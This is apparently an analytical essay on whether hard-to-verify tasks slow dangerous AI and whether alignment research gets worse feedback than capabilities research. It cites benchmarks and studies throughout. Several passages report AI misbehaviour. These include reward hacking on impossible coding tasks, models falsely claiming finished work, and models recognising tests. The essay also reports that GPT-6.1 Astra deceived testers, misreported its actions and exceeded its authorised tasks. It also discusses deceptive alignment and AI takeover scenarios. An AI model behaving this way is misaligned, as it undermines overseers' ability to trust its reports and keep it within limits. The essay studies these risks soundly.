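Buyers may not need to check the work themselves if the seller agrees to pay for mistakes. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, quotes Catalini predicting that the companies able to understand and insure these risks will be the ones that profit. An insurer still needs to know how often the AI fails, but estimating that from thousands of past cases is easier than judging whether one piece of work is correct. This works when failures are discovered soon enough for the insurer to price them. A company can reverse a bad code change within the hour, but a flawed pension plan may look sound for decades.

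## Do hard-to-verify tasks delay dangerous AI enough to buy time for safety?

Slow checking is a drawback for businesses, but if it means AI acquires judgement last, people may have time to prepare before AI systems can do serious harm. How much time depends on which dangerous abilities need judgement, and results from some of the most worrying ones can be checked quickly.

### Dangerous abilities and how fast they give feedback

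An exploit is an input that makes a program do something its designers meant to prevent, such as revealing a password file. Whoever tries one usually learns at once whether it worked, and can change it and try again. Writing exploits therefore has both advantages that Greenblatt sees in easily checked work. Attempts can be scored automatically in training, and an AI can check its own work on the job.

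Scores have risen quickly on two benchmarks that ask a model to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards of the public version, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Models may have read about some of these flaws in pretraining, so the scores could overstate their skill with new ones.

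The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can complete a whole break-in, using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance, but both versions completed a kind of attack that earlier models had not.

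The simulation has no defenders who respond, so feedback is clearer than in a real attack. A real attacker may get only a few tries before somebody notices, and can't tell from a quiet network whether they are undetected or being watched. Staying hidden is therefore harder to check than getting in. That may slow attacks on well-defended targets, but it offers less protection to the many organisations that don't monitor their networks closely.

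Persuasion depends on tact and on reading other people, but researchers can measure it by counting its results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A person may donate or refuse for reasons unrelated to the argument, but averaging over many conversations solves this. Suppose one version of a model persuades 10% of people to donate and another persuades 12%. Researchers would need about 3,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be a large study for a university but a small one for a company whose model talks to millions of people.

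Donations are relatively easy to verify because the result is known at the end of the conversation. It is much harder to find out whether somebody still holds a new belief a year later, or whether a campaign changed the outcome of an election.

Laboratory biology gives slower feedback. Cells can take days to grow, and when an experiment fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some had help from AI, and others had only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

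This result is reassuring but weak. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI help doubled the success rate, a trial this size would have only about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. Still, the obstacle is partly physical, because an AI adviser doesn't see the mistakes a novice makes by hand and better reasoning alone doesn't make cells grow faster.

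Some dangers would require both judgement and physical industry. In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt forecasts when AI will reach "parity" in different fields, meaning that an organisation would be better off dismissing everybody who works in that field than going back to the AI of 2020. His median forecast is early 2031 for AI research and late 2034 for everything needed to maintain and improve AI technology and to win wars, including manufacturing, mining, logistics and military strategy. He stresses that his median for the delay between two milestones is shorter than the difference between their median dates, because a few very slow scenarios push the later date back.

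The difficulty of verifying some tasks offers little protection against AI that breaks into computers or persuades people one at a time. It offers more protection where feedback is slow or the work is physical, at least while AI improves at roughly its present speed.

### Which parts of AI research have a cheap check?

Any such protection could shrink if AI begins to speed up its own development. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Whether hard-to-verify tasks delay dangerous AI for long therefore depends heavily on whether they slow AI research.

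Greenblatt thinks that little of the AI research companies do today is both easy to check and free of any need for new ideas. He lists some kinds of work that qualify:

- writing fast code for an experiment from an exact specification, since researchers can run it at small scale and compare the results with those of a slower version they trust
- building internal tools that somebody has specified well
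- running experiments with cheap results, such as trying different prompts on a good benchmark

Many improvements to a full-scale training run are not easy to verify, because only expensive experiments can show whether the faster version still trains the model properly. Greenblatt is unsure whether building practice environments for reinforcement learning is easy to verify, because it isn't easy to tell whether an environment is sound, and it is unclear how much harm a large number of flawed ones would do.

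OpenAI's success rates for agents roughly fit this division, at 35% for launching training runs and 79% for monitoring them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. A researcher discovers a wrong technical answer by trying it, but may notice a flawed environment only from the behaviour of the model trained in it.

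When a check exists but is very expensive, a company can run it only a few times, so choosing what to check matters a lot. Suppose that 5% of ideas for improving a model are good, and that a company can afford to test five of them at full scale. If it chooses at random, it has a 23% chance of finding at least one good idea. If its researchers have enough taste that 20% of the ideas they choose are good, the chance is 67%. A company choosing at random would need to test about 22 ideas to match them. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person doesn't reduce that number unless it can find a cheaper way to screen ideas first.

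Greenblatt likewise argues that AI would have to match or exceed the best human experts' research taste to get more out of expensive experiments than they do, a level he considers at least several years away at the current rate. Training AI directly on such experiments is hard, because developers generally can't let a model use as much computing power in each practice attempt as it would use on a real project. But he thinks skill learned on smaller experiments might carry over.

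The last step of research, deciding what the results mean, has no automatic check either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both studies. A second run of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

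Two studies are very little evidence, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. If the agents' work had been as good as an average submission and the authors had applied the conference's standard, they would have rejected both studies 56% of the time. The authors had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. But the engineering was clearly easier for the agents than producing a result the experts would accept.

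### Why Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate

Greenblatt thinks little AI research is easy to check, but he still raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He counts the research as fully automated if dismissing every human researcher would slow it by only about 5%. He gives 30% for the weaker milestone of parity.

His main reason is that AI has done things he did not expect so soon, which suggests reinforcement learning works better than he had thought. Progress on easily checked software tasks also seems to be speeding up as each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, and the same could happen on other tasks. Fairly simple software for coordinating agents also greatly improved their results, so these models can probably do more than their public use shows.

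As he understands it, much of today's research progress comes from fairly unexciting work that doesn't depend heavily on new ideas, so extremely fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot. With moderately better taste, AI might resemble such engineers. People would still supply the ideas and some of the taste, while AI did months of work on a project by itself.

Greenblatt uses an extreme case to show that speed can partly replace judgement. Suppose AI could do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but was no better than today's AI at anything else. He thinks AI research would still accelerate massively, though probably by very different methods from today's, such as running enormous numbers of tiny experiments. In the example with 5% good ideas, this would amount to finding a test that uses little compute and sorts most of the bad ideas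 from the good ones. It is unclear how well results from tiny experiments predict what happens in a large model. Where they predict it badly, the company would still have to choose which large experiments to run.

Greenblatt's forecast has changed direction before. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that full automation of AI research in under three years looked about half as likely as he had previously thought. He also calls the new probabilities unstable, so the rise from 15% to 30% shows the direction of his update more reliably than its size.

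Other forecasters disagree with him in both directions. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that Jack Clark put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 above 60%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave about 10% for full automation within 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She thought AI still lacked research judgement and creativity, but she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out automation soon.

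Cotra also explains why fast engineering may go further than it first appears. Like the commenter on Greenblatt's post, she thinks very long software projects mostly break down into short tasks, so agents that can reliably do two-week tasks might keep a project of any size moving, with some of them managing the others. She doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. If so, that part would still depend on judgement.

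### An earlier attempt to measure the delay

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (April 2025) tried to estimate how long missing feedback would delay a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. They started with AI that can do well on a benchmark of AI research tasks with objective scores, and estimated how long each remaining gap would take to close.

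One gap was the ability to work without outside feedback. To close it, an AI would have to complete month-long software projects from a vague description, without the tests that a benchmark supplies. The median estimates of how long this would take were 3 months for Jurkovic, 6 for Lifland and about 18 for a pair of professional forecasters. These assume the 2024 speed of AI progress, so if progress is now twice as fast, 18 months becomes 9.

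The estimates point to a delay of months, but they are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range ran from under a month to nearly four years. He and Jurkovic based their figures on how much agents' scores fell when they had only one attempt instead of keeping the best of several. The benchmark still scored that one attempt, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder a task becomes when nobody can score it. Their definition of a superhuman coder also leaves out choosing ideas and deciding priorities, the skills a longer delay would have to depend on.

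### What the companies' figures show

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the company's research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

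OpenAI calculated these success rates only for tasks whose outcome an automated classifier could determine, which probably excluded many hard-to-verify tasks. The rates are therefore better evidence about checkable research than about research as a whole. The same report shows that high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what the agents write.

The agents' success rate had risen further by October, but OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the rate would rise even if the agents were no better. If they instead began to delegate harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement.

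OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas in its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained of low-quality output that needed close review. One pretraining researcher felt they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

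Another OpenAI survey gives a rough sense of how far the company is from Greenblatt's parity. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their teammates. At parity, they would give up all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey covered only coding agents over a few months, and people may undervalue a tool or overvalue their colleagues. But an answer of 40% means that agents already do a great deal of the work while people still contribute something the agents can't.

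Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The term comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. No task that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

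The 26% figure is hard to turn into a forecast. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how much that share of the work affects the pace of research. Epoch AI also warns that future AI research might not resemble what people do now. AI systems may not need to do some tasks on the list, such as writing a memo for colleagues, so a count of automated tasks could stay low even as research sped up.

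### How much faster is research already?

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on speed. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

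Most of this acceleration came from AI assisting people, with few contributions from AI working alone, which is close to what Greenblatt's argument about fast engineers predicts. It also supports METR's (2026) point, made in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, that AI research could speed up substantially well before anybody fully automates it. If so, it is a mistake to expect trouble only after AI acquires taste.

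How much AI speeds up research is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up research and that it is hard to tell by how much.

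OpenAI's tracking suggests a smaller speed-up. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company measured progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so the speed-up would be only 1.17. The two periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ, so the comparison with Anthropic's 1.9 is loose. But OpenAI's staff also use agents very heavily, and if heavy use were enough to double the speed of research, we would expect a larger rise.

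Anthropic staff feel that AI makes them much more than twice as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-reports like this are unreliable, as METR has argued about an earlier staff survey. If the figure were right, the formula for the limit on speed-up would imply that AI speeds up about 55% of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. The remaining 45% would include waiting for experiments to finish as well as judgement, so even this generous reading doesn't show how much of the work is hard to verify.

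METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or improvements in technique would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it said its picture of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

### Months or years?

The case for a delay of years rests on skills AI still lacks. Agents did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' trials, people supplied nearly all the main ideas in OpenAI's models, and Greenblatt expects AI to take several more years to match top researchers' taste. Even after he raised his estimate, his median forecast for parity in AI research was almost five years away. On this view, companies will speed up the engineering but won't have enough computing power to run all the experiments their agents propose, so they will depend on people to choose which ones to run.

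People who expect a much shorter delay accept most of these facts but think they matter less. They argue that companies don't need AI with excellent taste, because a few researchers with good taste can direct many fast agents. OpenAI's researchers already work this way. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least sixteen. At Anthropic, if METR is right, this kind of assistance has been enough to double the pace.

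Even a permanent bottleneck might leave little time for safety work. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years away at the old pace of research. At OpenAI's apparent speed-up of 1.17, it would arrive in about five years, and at METR's estimate for Anthropic, in about three. If AI eventually did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. The capability would then arrive in a little over a year, even though people were still indispensable throughout.

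This example also shows why the two sides can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People struck by how much judgement AI lacks will notice that the speedup can't exceed fivefold, while people worried about safety will notice that fivefold is already very fast. The disagreement that matters is about how much of the research people must do themselves, and whether large numbers of cheap experiments can shrink that share.

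Measurements over the next year or two could help settle this. If judgement is the main limit, further gains in coding ability should speed up progress less and less, and researchers should spend more of their time choosing between experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. If fast engineering is enough, the pace of progress should keep rising with the number of agents. So far OpenAI's numbers fit the first pattern better and Anthropic's fit the second, but both could change with the next model.

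On balance, the evidence suggests that hard-to-verify tasks will delay full automation, probably by years, but will delay the acceleration that makes AI research dangerous by much less. That acceleration has already begun at at least one leading company, and it did not require AI to develop good research taste first. For software exploits, the delay is more or less over.

### Would safety benefit from the delay?

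A delay helps only if people can use it, and a third view holds that the bottleneck is bad for safety. If AI becomes very good at engineering while its judgement stays mediocre, it will speed up research that has good metrics, and safety research may have fewer of them. In Greenblatt's trials on small safety projects, agents completed work that would take a person from a day to a few weeks, but poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. On this view, people would face more capable systems sooner without becoming correspondingly better at making them safe.

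Part of the difficulty already shows in how companies judge whether they are in danger. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. In August 2026, it reported publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

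In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). According to FutureSearch (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

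These judgements concern a quantity that nobody can measure directly, and the people making them see different parts of the evidence. So deciding whether safety measures need to become stricter is itself a hard-to-verify task. An outside reviewer with unusual access could narrow the disagreement but not end it. The public, which can't see most of the evidence, has to trust one side or the other.

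The bottleneck has two benefits for safety. As long as AI can't choose good research directions, people have to choose them, and they can notice problems and stop. A company that depends on a few hundred experienced researchers also depends on their willingness to continue, which gives them influence they would lose after full automation. Both benefits weaken as each person supervises more agents, since someone directing sixteen agents can't closely follow what each one does.

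Companies can also move people to safety work. From January to September 2026, the documented time that OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%. In absolute terms, this was the largest increase of any major research area at the company. OpenAI says the growth picked up after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If hard-to-verify work needs people, adding people is the right response, although hours worked don't measure how much the research achieved.

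Computing power is easier to move than people, but it doesn't necessarily move to safety work. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding early signs of critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the drop, so the total used for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

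## Does alignment get worse feedback than capabilities?

Capabilities and alignment researchers both try many things that fail, and both need to find out which ones failed. If alignment researchers find out less often, or only after something has gone badly wrong, then speeding up both kinds of research will make AI systems more capable without giving people better reasons to trust those systems.

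People who worry about this often run three differences together. Capabilities are easier to measure than alignment, failures of capability are safer to observe, and researchers can usually try again after one. A failure can be easy to deal with in one of these respects and hard in another:

| Failure | Can a test detect it? | Is it safe to observe? | Can developers try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
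| A model gets mathematics problems wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A very large training run produces a weak model | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a high price |
| A model flatters the people who rate it | Often not, because they like it | Mostly | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Agents break into another company's computers during a test | Yes | No | Yes |
| A highly capable system takes control away from people | Perhaps only when it is too late | No | No |

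Flattery and the danger of letting agents attack real computers need different fixes. Better tests would help raters notice when a model is flattering them, while a more secure laboratory would contain the agents.

### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expected machine learning to improve people's ability to "get what we can measure", and thought this could lead to a slow catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical LessWrong post, summarises his reasoning that easy-to-measure goals are generally easier to pursue, and that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI improves, it could push the measurable goals far beyond the point where they match what people want. A social media company, for example, can count clicks as they happen but has no comparable count of whether its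 users are better off.

In the discussion under his post, Christiano wrote that developers could probably prevent robots from attacking people by training systems to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, and understanding the problem would require dealing with facts beyond human comprehension. Another participant, Carl Shulman, thought this situation would not last because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align their systems further and reverse most of the damage. That is plausible if people can tell that there is damage to reverse.

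Progress is easier to measure in capabilities research because researchers can score something close to what they want to improve. They train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave once people rely on it, and they can't observe this in advance. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about, which is itself a fuzzy task.

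A good test result is therefore weaker evidence in alignment than in most engineering. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, where engineers can test a design, change it if it does badly and be fairly confident if it does well. Cars don't usually behave differently because they are being tested. Volkswagen, however, programmed some diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and regulators believed the results for years. A capable AI model might recognise a test without anybody programming it to.

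### Why the world corrects mistakes but not goals

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, gave a more fundamental reason for the difference. He argues that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like. A model with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training then corrects whatever produced them. But many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training, and nothing in the outside world pushes a system towards the one its developers intended. He concludes that once a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, they will extend further than its alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), his colleague Nate Soares calls this one of the most central technical challenges in the field.

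*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, uses a pair of examples to show how the correction works. In the first, a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. Later the model uses a logarithm while designing a suspension bridge, and the simulated bridge performs badly in a storm. To get the bridge right, the model has to find the error and recalculate, and its trainers don't need to know about the quirk.

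Suppose that data meant to teach niceness also gives slightly higher scores for flattery, and that the model comes to value making people psychologically dependent on it. The model might notice this, but it can only use the values it already has, including the faulty one, to decide whether to change. It could drop the flattery, drop the niceness or blend the two into something new, and no observable failure, such as a collapsed bridge, would show which choice was wrong.

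The same essay argues that sloppy training harms abilities less than values, for a related reason. If developers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model would still know more than before. Almost any data about the world teaches a model something useful, but only carefully designed training teaches it a particular set of values.

Yudkowsky and the Goodfire essay both rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than for descendants as such. When their descendants invented contraception, most people felt no urge to correct the mismatch. But people do try to correct abilities that work badly in modern life, for example by calming themselves when adrenaline disrupts their thinking in an exam.

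The analogy is limited because evolution could only select people for having descendants, while developers can reward a model for particular answers, read its written reasoning and retrain it when they dislike what they find. Yudkowsky anticipates that people will dismiss the comparison and replies that evolution is the only known case of optimisation producing general intelligence. A single case is some evidence, but it can't show which features of evolution caused the mismatch.

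The argument about self-correction is stronger, though it shows only that nothing corrects values automatically. People can still correct them if they can see the fault and the system can't stop them.

### When observing the failure is the danger

Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* about tasks that are "unsafe to verify". His trade-off between direct and safe feedback applies to both kinds of research, so he compares the choices available in each. For a company that wants economically productive AI, he imagines three ways to train it:

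1. Maximise the value of a virtual trading wallet.
2. Maximise the value of a real trading wallet.
3. Maximise the valuation of a company by any legal means.

Each step brings the reward closer to what the company wants and raises the financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and even a company reckless enough to choose the last method could learn something from several attempts. Profit can also stand in for results that are hard to score, such as the quality of a document about company culture, which may eventually affect profit.

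A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research makes the same point on a larger scale. Capabilities research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, while alignment research can rely only on human judgement, which may be faulty. Another commenter on the essay imagines giving an AI an account with $100,000 and promising it a reward if its owner can withdraw $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before giving the reward, so that lawyers, accountants or public complaints could expose any wrongdoing. The owner wouldn't need to be good at evaluating business plans, and the method could work for much of the economy. It would stop working once the AI could seize the reward.

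Revenue gives alignment some feedback too, because customers will stop using an agent that deletes their files. But it rewards only good behaviour that customers notice, and some may pay more for a model that flatters them.

The most direct alignment experiment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the resulting catastrophe and adjust the training. At the other extreme, developers could reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which is safe to run but may teach a model to be convincing rather than correct. Griffin asks whether there is a useful option between these extremes. He expects the answer to depend on how much we can learn about much more capable models from experiments on today's, and on whether models improve gradually or in jumps. He argues that collecting feedback on capabilities isn't itself the source of danger, although using AI to improve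 capabilities could still produce a misaligned system.

The chance to try again is a separate matter from safety, and it changes the arithmetic. Suppose that a capabilities team tries ten methods, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Now suppose that a developer releases ten generations of AI, each with a 2% chance of a failure that nobody can reverse. The chance of at least one such failure is

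1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Repeated attempts help a team that can discard its failures, but they increase the danger from a developer when a single failure could cause serious harm. In other sciences, Bowkis and colleagues observe, repeated attempts have corrected many errors that individual experts missed. This works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. In alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

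How often developers face a failure of this kind depends partly on whether earlier models show signs of it. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only once a system is dangerous. His main example is a system that deliberately deceives its developers by appearing more aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem first appears at a typical point, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would emerge only after it. Researchers could produce such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them and hope that their solutions carried over to dangerous systems.

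Others expect more warning. One reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the steps between models are getting smaller as companies release them more often. Christiano thought most ways an AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors people rely on would pass through stages with visible hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and training could penalise. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. If he is right, developers will be able to try again after many alignment failures before they reach one where they can't.

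### The argument that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Two of his reasons come from machine learning. First, people often write about values, so a language model learns what people consider good largely as a by-product of pretraining, and its ethical judgements are not obviously worse than a person's. Second, reward models are often a very small addition to a large model, sometimes a single layer. If such a small addition can turn what the model already knows into a score for its behaviour, judging behaviour must be the easy part.

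He also argues that an uncertain judge can be cautious and treat anything unfamiliar as bad without losing much, whereas a system trying to achieve something difficult has to explore and take the right risks. His remaining reasons are that checking is generally easier than producing, and that people, including young children, are much better at knowing whether they like a situation than at bringing one about.

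Much of this is persuasive about everyday behaviour, where readers can recognise a rude reply or an ignored instruction and their ratings can train a model out of it. Caution helps less where the judge is confidently wrong, because a confident judge gives no reason to hesitate. The examples from human life also mostly involve people reacting to results they can see. It is much easier to dislike a bad pension than to recognise, thirty years earlier, that a pension plan will turn out badly.

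A more serious difficulty is that a model can understand human values without acting on them. A large model learns from its training text what people value, and also what they approve of by mistake. Yudkowsky argues that the best predictor of human ratings will predict the raters' systematic errors along with their values. A more capable model could therefore be better at telling good work from work that merely pleases the raters, and if training rewarded the work that pleases them, this knowledge would help it exploit their errors.

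Millidge concedes that a model trained directly against a reward model may find its weaknesses, especially when the reward model is much less capable, as happened in the experiments with AI judges. He also leaves open whose values an AI should have and exactly how developers can make it act on them. He claims that if AI systems fail, the cause is unlikely to be an inability to understand human values, and he is probably right on that narrower point.

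OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives some evidence about the step from understanding to behaviour. Researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well when they have a chance to misbehave, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions with checkable answers, without any safety training.

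The documents affected behaviour only in situations that resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. On more varied chat tests, the two usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, average scores didn't differ significantly. Training on documents about good behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a different setting, although stories about AI are a small part of what pretraining teaches about human values.

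Another result supports Millidge. On every chat test except one about blackmail, alignment scores rose as the models received more reinforcement learning, even though the rewards had nothing to do with values. Capability training can therefore improve some behaviour. We don't know whether the improvement holds in much larger models, or whether some of it came from models recognising that they were being tested.

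The last argument against the asymmetry is that capabilities researchers also struggle to judge ideas before an expensive full-scale run. Griffin grants this and considers infrequent rewards a problem for both fields. The run eventually shows whether an idea works, though, and a bad idea usually just wastes money. The argument weakens the claim that capabilities are always easy to measure, but the two fields still differ in safety and in the chance to try again.

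### Cheating that researchers can measure

Some alignment failures are as easy to measure as wrong answers in mathematics. To test for reward hacking, researchers give a model programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so if a solution passes, the model must have cheated. In one set that OpenAI describes, some tasks require an unachievable running speed, some require impossibly short code, and some require accuracy so high that it encourages the model to train on the test data.

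Bowkis and colleagues cite results from system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. The 29% already mentioned for GPT-5.5 is how often it falsely claimed to have finished the work, so the two numbers don't show which model is more honest. Neither shows how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks.

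These tests for cheating have the advantages that alignment is supposed to lack. They give a clear score, a failure harms nobody, and developers can retrain the model and run the test again. Yet models released in 2026 still cheated at high rates, so poor feedback can't be the only obstacle. Companies may be putting too little effort into fixing this, or training on hard tasks may keep teaching models to cheat faster than companies remove the habit.

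The tests also work only because their designers know that success is impossible, so any claim of success must be false. Researchers can't rule out a claim that way when they don't know whether an open question can be solved. Bowkis and colleagues add that current models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. More capable models may do neither.

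### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

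Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. But it could also turn to outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the gains in persistence did not make up for the failures.

This example supports the view that alignment gets adequate feedback. OpenAI could compare the new model with the old one, detect that it was worse and keep it from the public. The company could also try again. It planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6.

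The same facts support the pessimists. More training produced a more capable but less trustworthy model, which is roughly what Soares would expect if capabilities generalize further than alignment. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards an agent for finishing its task may teach it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Even when developers measure both task completion and respect for limits accurately, improving one can worsen the other, and commercial pressure favours task completion until the agent's violations embarrass the developer.

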